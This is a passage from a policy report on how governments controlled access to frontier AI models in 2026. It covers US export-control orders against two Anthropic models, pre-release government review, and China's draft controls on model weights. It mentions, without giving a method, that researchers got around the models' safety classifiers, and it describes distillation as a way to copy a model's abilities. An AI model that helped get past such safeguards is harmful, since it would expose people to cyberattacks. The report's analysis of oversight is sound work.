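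Congress may add to that power. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control foreigners' use of restricted items over a network, as well as physical shipments. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) reports almost 14 minutes of debate. The advocacy group FDD Action supports the bill in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) as a way to stop foreign adversaries from using American chips through cloud services.

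The bill would go further than the November rule, which works through chip exports and so does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The bill might also let BIS control online use of a model, but probably only if BIS first made the model's weights a controlled item again. The Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee, where PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still lists it. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

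## The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic to bar foreigners from using two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over the internet. It did not use 4E091, its unenforced control on model weights, which deliberately excluded that kind of use. Within hours Anthropic turned off both models for all its customers, including Americans. The department withdrew the restriction 18 days later.

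### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic had already restricted the first model in this series on its own initiative. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme meant to help defenders repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which are flaws still unknown to a program's makers.

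The programme grew quickly. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries were joining the original 50 or so, and that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The same day, the White House issued an executive order on voluntary government review of new models.

Anthropic wanted to offer models of this strength to everyone eventually. It wrote on 2 June that this would need very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it judged its safeguards good enough, and on 9 June it released one new model in two versions:

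- Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation, and if a request seems to involve hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.
- Claude Mythos 5 was for Glasswing members. It is the same underlying model with the safeguards against hacking lifted.

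The safety of the public version therefore depended heavily on the classifiers. Anthropic reported at the launch that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such techniques completely, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch anyone using them.

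### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. It required an "individually-validated license" before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. As an is-informed letter, it took effect at once. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, but he did not explain how they would do so.

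The requirement covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, except lawful permanent residents. It also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

American citizens in the United States did not need a licence, but they lost the models too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. A few more days might not have been enough, because many people use a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a customer's internal tools and automated agents may pass requests to a restricted model on behalf of foreign employees. An American bank with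 programmers in India, for example, would have had to work out which of its systems called Fable 5 and who was using each one.

Anthropic's other models stayed online. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that some Glasswing members could still use Mythos Preview, the older model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws.

### What the government and Anthropic disagreed about

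The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. The researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic agree on this, but disagree about how dangerous the finding was and how Anthropic responded to it.

Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the bypass made it possible to operate "a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort after it refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

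Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. According to the statement, the bypass had exposed minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic argued that developers could hardly release new models if the government recalled every model with this kind of weakness.

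On 30 June Anthropic reported that several weaker models it had tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company's first statement had not mentioned this. Every model Anthropic tested could write such code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

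Anthropic's evidence about what the bypass gave an attacker is better than anything the government has made public. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards from before and after the order and found both sets extraordinarily strong.

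But a harmless bypass can still be a sign that a worse one exists, and officials had to decide quickly whether to wait for one to appear. The tests also don't settle whether Anthropic refused a direct request, as it was accused of doing. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release. If true, this makes the sudden change three days later harder to explain. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether officials had first sought a voluntary pause and whether other public models had the same abilities (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). In August a group of senators was still asking what standards the government had used.

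The order may have been partly political. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. If the order was partly a punishment, it is weaker evidence that governments restrict models because the models are dangerous. However, Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of its new model GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

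### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

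Is-informed letters are fairly routine. The department has used them for years to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

That breadth is a poor fit for section 744.22, which concerns a short list of countries, including China and Russia. Under the order, Anthropic needed a licence even to serve a hospital in Denmark. The government could reply that a Russian intelligence officer can open an account in Denmark, and that nobody can tell from a prompt who is typing it. That worry is reasonable, but it would apply to almost any useful online service. The House members raised a procedural problem with section 4817. They pointed out that it provides for interagency consultation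 and public notice before the department identifies a technology for control, and asked whether the department had skipped these steps.

It was also unclear what exactly the government was controlling. Lawyers at Mayer Brown observe on Mondaq that 4E091 had covered a model's weights, whereas the letter appeared to treat the whole model as controlled technology. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item.

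### Whether remote use is an export

The most serious legal objection was that Anthropic's customers never receive the model, and BIS had said in three earlier opinions that its rules did not cover similar arrangements.

In 2008, a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security about cloud computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that selling computing capacity is not subject to the export regulations, because the provider does not ship or transmit any controlled item to the user. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about customers' nationality. Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* describes another opinion, from 2011, under which a foreign employee does not receive a deemed export of customers' data just by maintaining the servers that hold it.

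The third opinion comes closest to Anthropic's case. A company wanted to let people use software on its servers without downloading it, including encryption software restricted for some foreign governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that this would not be an export of software, so even those governments could use it without a licence. If the same reasoning applies to Fable 5, a Canadian who uses it from Toronto has not received an export of the model.

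Each of these opinions answers only one company's question, based on the facts that company supplied. The 2014 opinion adds that "there may be export of technology in this context", and the text that a model produces could be such technology. BIS also warned in 2009 that, in certain cases, a provider may still need a licence if it knows that its service will directly help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons. But none of this establishes that using a model is an export. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that its members thought BIS lacked power over remote access.

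The government's best reply is that access might transfer some of a model's abilities, even though the weights never leave the data centre. Through "distillation", someone can put a very large number of questions to a model and train another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this.

Harvard Law Review answers by comparing access to a model with access to object code, which a computer runs directly. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code towards the source code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release. This argument is strong for foreigners inside the country but less direct for users abroad, since sending object code out of the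 country can be an export. With a model like Fable 5, however, the company does not send users even the object code.

A court might have settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, was building Fable 5 into its product and employed developers who worked from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington and asked the judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company argued that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

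Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. As with Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules, the government relaxed the restriction before a court had made a final ruling on whether it was lawful. The government can therefore claim the same authority again, and the next company to receive such a letter will have no ruling to rely on.

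### How the restriction ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counts more than 100 American institutions on the list, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model.

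The letter changed the basis of the restriction on Mythos 5 from the user's nationality to the user's employer. Two weeks earlier, a French engineer at an American power company would have needed a licence because she was French. Now she could use the model if her employer was on the list, but an engineer at a French power company still could not. Some foreign members of Glasswing thus lost access to a tool that Anthropic had offered them weeks before. Semafor reports that US officials thought some Glasswing partners were too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

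Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, which remained under the original restriction. He also kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. He said in his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that exports and deemed exports of the two models no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

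It came back with stricter safeguards. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. According to Lutnick's letter, the company also committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its announcement, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and to set aside computing power for government research.

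The 30 June letter had no expiry date. Spencer Fane quotes a passage in which the department reserves the right to consider "reimposing a license requirement" if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The department did not say what would count as a breach, and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

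### The case for the order and the case against it

Supporters of the order can point out that Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities, and had publicly described Fable 5 as the same kind of model behind a set of filters. When a respected partner reported a gap in those filters, officials could reasonably be alarmed without being certain of the harm. Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt the legal theory but accept that the public record gave BIS some factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence.

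An is-informed letter was also fast, which mattered because a published rule can take months and a jailbreak can spread online in an afternoon. Within three weeks, the order had led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards and promise officials earlier access to new models. Some of this cooperation might have come without so drastic a measure, since Anthropic says it had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years.

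The order was much broader than the problem that prompted it. The bypass concerned Fable 5's filters, but the government also restricted Mythos 5, whose approved users did not need to get around the filters against hacking. Concern about links to China may have been a separate reason to worry about who those users were, but it would justify reviewing particular partners, not cutting off all of them. The restriction also took a defensive tool away from organisations that were using it to repair software. Axios reports that the restriction weakened allied countries' cyber defences.

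Five Democratic senators warned the administration on 3 August that customers may switch to Chinese models if they cannot predict whether American ones will stay available. Their letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) says that the share price of one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the order. The rise shows what investors expected, and is not evidence that many customers switched. RUSI, a British think tank, says the order showed that even an ally could lose a frontier model overnight. It expects such restrictions to encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones.

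Most of the main critics accepted that the government should have some power to restrict AI models. The senators conceded that officials may have been responding to real security concerns, and asked for a law that would set clear standards. Anthropic took a similar position on the night of the order, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. In its view, this order met none of those conditions. Much of the argument was therefore about procedure and evidence. A law of the kind that Anthropic and the senators wanted would make future restrictions easier to defend in court.

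### What became of the power, and of foreign access

The order shows that commercial interests don't always prevent a government from restricting access to AI models. The US government was friendly to the AI industry, yet it was willing to cut off allies and paying customers at a few hours' notice, without showing them its evidence.

The order gives weaker support to the no-equal-access version of the claim. For two weeks nearly everyone, including Americans, lost access to Mythos 5. Then, from 26 to 30 June, more than 100 American institutions were free to use it while foreign organisations still needed a licence. This version of the claim predicts that inequality, but it lasted only four days, and by the end of the month the government had decided to let foreigners use both models. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the government will keep a lasting ban on foreign use of a model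 whose safeguards it accepts.

The episode better supports the reserved-power version. Lutnick explicitly kept the option of bringing back the licence requirement, and Anthropic accepted conditions while that threat remained. But the power may not be lawful, at least for remote use. The episode is not evidence for or against the no-download version, because Anthropic never offered the public the weights of either model.

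There is no public sign that the department has reimposed the requirement. But such letters are private, and the June order became public mainly because Anthropic announced it.

Foreign organisations did not get Mythos 5 as soon as the controls ended on 30 June. Anthropic had by then restored the model only to a set of American organisations, and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, states that the next version, Mythos 5.1, was limited to American organisations as of September. If that is right, foreign organisations were still at a disadvantage more than two months after the controls ended. By late November Anthropic was offering a newer version to vetted security teams and life scientists who applied through its verification programmes, according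 to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A foreign company that could not get Mythos in the summer would have found it hard to tell whether Anthropic or the US government had made the decision.

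## US government review before release

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. Participation is officially voluntary, which would leave American companies free to release frontier models without asking anyone. But if companies can't decline in practice, the United States has a licensing system for frontier models that Congress did not vote on.

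### What the order provides

The government was already testing unreleased models under agreements with their developers. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI promised CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, early access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

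The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Officials must develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models meet it and so count as "covered frontier models". Because the tests cover only hacking, a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order.

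A developer that takes part can ask officials whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the order does not define a trusted partner. It adds that developers of models with strong cyber abilities should expect to have to ask the government whether the order applies to them, since the tests are secret.

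The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the developer can then withhold the model from the public. A company could therefore comply by giving officials a model on 1 October, giving it to a few banks and utilities on 31 October, and keeping it from everyone else until the new year.

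The White House had considered stricter terms. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft that Trump abandoned in May gave the government up to 90 days for review, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes his decision to abandon it to concern that the order could make American AI less competitive. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made review mandatory.

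Section 3(c) of the signed version states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to the review process, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export control. Horizonlaunchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that neither the order nor the accompanying national security memorandum mentioned export controls. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the order.

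### GPT-5.6 and its twenty customers

Officials had 60 days to design the review process, but its first big test came after three weeks. OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to limit the release to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Fable 5 was still offline at the time, so OpenAI could see what had happened to a competitor that had a dispute with the government.

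OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the models to about 20 organisations. Accounts differ on who chose them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which sounds as if OpenAI only notified officials. But the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). Both accounts could be true if OpenAI proposed the names and officials could reject them. That would also fit the order, under which developers and the government choose trusted partners together.

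OpenAI publicly objected, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company had some reason to think the caution was excessive. By its own assessment, even Sol, the strongest of the three models, did not reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also held back Terra, although it performed about as well as the existing GPT-5.5, at half the price.

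*OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported on 8 July that the Commerce Department had cleared a wide release. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites an Axios report that the White House had given clearance after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. OpenAI scheduled the general launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The delay was short, but the term "clearance" is odd because the process officially has no preclearance requirement.

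### A framework that the public can't read

The administration finished the framework at the start of August and described it to selected companies on 4 August. Those present agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). The White House decided not to publish it, so most public information about it comes from people who attended the briefings.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers frontier models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that it does not clearly define the last two conditions. Open-weight models are exempt. During the 30-day review, which several agencies share, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because a late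 change to a model's safeguards can matter as much as its ability. It was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

A White House official defended the secrecy by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, since a developer could otherwise train a model to score just under the threshold, but the case for hiding the rules for choosing trusted partners seems weaker. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria officials use or who gets early access. One of its analysts, Juan Londoño, had warned in June that the selection of partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies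 in conflict with the administration, as Anthropic already was.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. A company that had not attended the August meetings therefore could not reliably tell whether its next model would need review, or whether officials were treating its competitors more leniently.

### GPT-6 Astra

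OpenAI's next major model, Astra, was much better at hacking. In early August, the company announced that Astra might reach the critical level, and this time it paused some internal work to add stricter safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating, the company's first. A model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

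The government also reviewed Astra. Altman acknowledged that the review was not mandatory but said "we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, which cites Axios. On 3 September OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for approved cybersecurity users, and promised it to all paying customers within days.

About four weeks passed between the August announcement and the launch. OpenAI's own safety work filled at least part of that time, so the government did not cause all of the delay. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* quotes neither side blaming the other, though Altman said the release had taken longer than he hoped. GPT-6 astra seems to have caused less friction with Washington than GPT-5.6 had, even though it is the more dangerous model. OpenAI may have learned to bring officials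 in earlier, and by September there was at least a process to follow.

### Limits that companies set themselves

Many of the restrictions on customers of closed models did not come from government review. A programmer in Shanghai, a Chinese-owned company in Singapore and a security researcher in Ohio may all be unable to use a model, or able to use only a weaker version, for reasons that have little to do with the executive order. The table gives examples of each kind of limit and who decided on it.

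| Limit | Example | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Country | OpenAI restricts its services in Hong Kong, where Google permits its own | The company, within US sanctions law |
| Ownership | In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms in places it does not serve, such as China | The company |
| Identity | In April 2025 OpenAI began asking some API customers for a government ID before they could use its most advanced models | The company |
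| Profession | Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams and life scientists | The company |
| Launch partners | About 20 organisations could use GPT-5.6 during its preview | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Approved list | More than 100 American institutions could use Mythos 5 without a licence from 26 to 30 June | The Commerce Department |

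Only the last of these limits was a legal requirement aimed at a particular model. Sanctions explain why American companies avoid some countries, but they don't explain why two companies under the same law treat Hong Kong differently. Companies also have commercial reasons to limit access, such as fear of copying and a shortage of computing power.

Developers also released separate versions for vetted users before the order. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose articles are machine-written, reported that the programme had three levels by May: a public model with the usual restrictions, a version with looser filters for defensive work, and a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Altman had dismissed Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing" days before OpenAI announced its own restricted model.

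Astra's restrictions depend on the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the version launched in September would review code for security flaws and help fix them, but would refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program showing that an attack works. Defenders often need such a program to check that a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to loosen this restriction for Daybreak members over the following weeks.

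A company's choice cannot always be separated from the government's. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, citing national security and doubts about the company's computing capacity. By 2 June Anthropic was adding about 150. So the objection was not a lasting veto, although officials may have changed their minds. After the letter of 12 June, every developer also had a new reason for caution. If a company now keeps a model from foreign customers because it fears an order, its decision is partly evidence about the government, even if no official has contacted it.

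### Whether the review amounts to a licence

In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the most direct statement of the threat. Michael is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump created after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed voluntary safety standards. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called those standards "morally binding". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force told developers early on to disclose incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

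In *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, Stan (2026) reports that Michael agreed when asked that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and cited the old limits on encryption as a precedent. Michael also said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model in June and was under export controls within two hours. Anthropic disputes the government's account of that episode, but the lesson for other companies is the same either way, because a senior official responsible for relations with the developers had publicly described export controls as a penalty for not cooperating.

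The review is not a licence in the ordinary sense, because no law forbids an American company to release a model that the NSA has never seen, and section 3(c) states that the order does not create one. Lawyers still advised clients to take the review seriously. Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as "voluntary in form" but with mandatory implications. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggested that developers plan their launches around a possible 30-day review.

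The best evidence that the US allows unrestricted release would be a company that refused review, released a model above the threshold and suffered no consequences. Meta came closest to refusing. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in late June the White House was still publicly urging Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI and Google already did. Public pressure is much milder than an export ban, but the case proves little unless Meta had a model dangerous enough to worry officials.

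By Michael's account, the government punished Anthropic for keeping a model on sale after someone had broken its safeguards, not for skipping a review. A person close to Anthropic claimed that officials had approved Fable 5 before its launch. If that is true, taking part in testing did not protect the company. An ordinary licence states what its holder may do and usually provides some way to challenge its loss. The executive order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer can accept the burdens of a licence without these protections.

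Government review has so far delayed models and changed their safeguards but has not kept them from the public. Officials allowed the release of GPT-5.6 after 13 days, and GPT-6 Astra went on sale although OpenAI rated its hacking ability as critical. Even Fable 5 returned within three weeks. If this is a licensing system, it has been a lenient one. A company might accept such terms even without a threat, because government testers can find dangerous flaws before criminals do.

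For the few American companies with the best closed models, review is voluntary in law but probably not in practice. They can't know what would happen if they refused, and the June letter showed that they could lose their whole foreign market overnight. This supports the no-conditions version of the claim fairly well, since a test before release is a condition on the model itself. The support is weaker for smaller developers, whose models the framework mostly leaves out, and absent for open-weight models, which it exempts.

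Export controls restrict foreigners, so a company that had verified every user's nationality could have kept serving Americans in June while it argued with the Commerce Department. Better identity checks would therefore weaken the government's power to stop a release at home. But they would also make it much easier to ban foreign users, because officials would no longer have to cut off American voters and businesses as well.

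## China's draft export controls on AI models

The American review framework exempts open-weight models, and the best of those come from China. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on the core technology of the country's most advanced models. If they adopt the proposal, a Chinese company will need a licence to send such a model's weights abroad or publish them online. MOFCOM promises to grant licences for online publication almost automatically.

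The document, Announcement 48, combines this proposal with a rule already in force. The proposal is a draft list of 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six AI technologies that the ministries would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence. Since 16 October, the rule has required companies to register exports of anything on the draft list with MOFCOM in advance.

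### The catalogue before AI models

The ministries want to add the 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export, which dates from China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. The catalogue originally covered ordinary technologies unrelated to security, according to *中国における「輸出禁止・輸出制限技術リスト」の施行について* (2023), a guide from CISTEC, a Japanese export control centre. A revision in 2020 added many security-related high-tech items.

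Companies may not export a prohibited technology. To export a restricted one, they must obtain a letter of intent from officials before serious negotiations begin, and then a licence. They can freely export technologies outside the catalogue, but must register the contract.

China also has separate control lists for dual-use items. The law firm Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), notes that the catalogue rests on trade law and is not part of the dual-use system. Officials can therefore list a technology for reasons other than military danger. The principles in MOFCOM and MOST's *中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录* (2023), an earlier edition of the catalogue, allow a prohibition to protect national security, the public interest, public morals, health or the environment. So a model's appearance in the catalogue would not by itself show that Beijing considers it dangerous.

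Beijing has already used the catalogue in a dispute over software. In 2020 the first Trump administration threatened to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. China then added algorithms to the catalogue, which gave officials a say in any sale that included them.

In a more recent case, Meta signed a deal in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. MOFCOM reviewed the sale, China's state planning agency led a security review, and the companies had to undo the deal. ChinaTalk (2026) argues that Announcement 48 turns this case into a general rule, because a company must now register any change that puts listed Chinese technology under foreign control. Once the final catalogue takes effect, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the start-up had first moved to Singapore.

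The idea of controlling models themselves became public in July 2026, when Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) says that the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) led the talks, which began in June. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

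The October draft is much milder than that last option. According to UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster quoted two Beijing lawyers who had compared the draft with a version from a few months earlier and found that officials had accepted several suggestions from companies.

### Three tests for a restricted model

The most important entry for frontier models covers the "core technology" of large models. This includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, the design of the network, and methods for training and running it efficiently. An exporter would need a licence for any of these if the model met at least one of three tests:

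- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure that BIS used in 4E091;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a public evaluation at the time of export.

No released Chinese model had met the computation test of 10^26 operations by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk, which used estimates by Epoch AI. The largest training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. By contrast, four Chinese models already had more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

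Many Chinese developers use a design called "mixture of experts", which runs only a small part of the network for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model can be very large without taking much computation to train. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, so Alibaba would have to train the model on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, 7 trillion tokens would be enough. A threshold based only on computation would therefore miss many of the best Chinese models, which the parameter test covers.

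Developers could avoid the control by keeping their models just below 2 trillion parameters, but few are likely to. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A company with such plans would have to scale them back a lot to avoid needing a licence.

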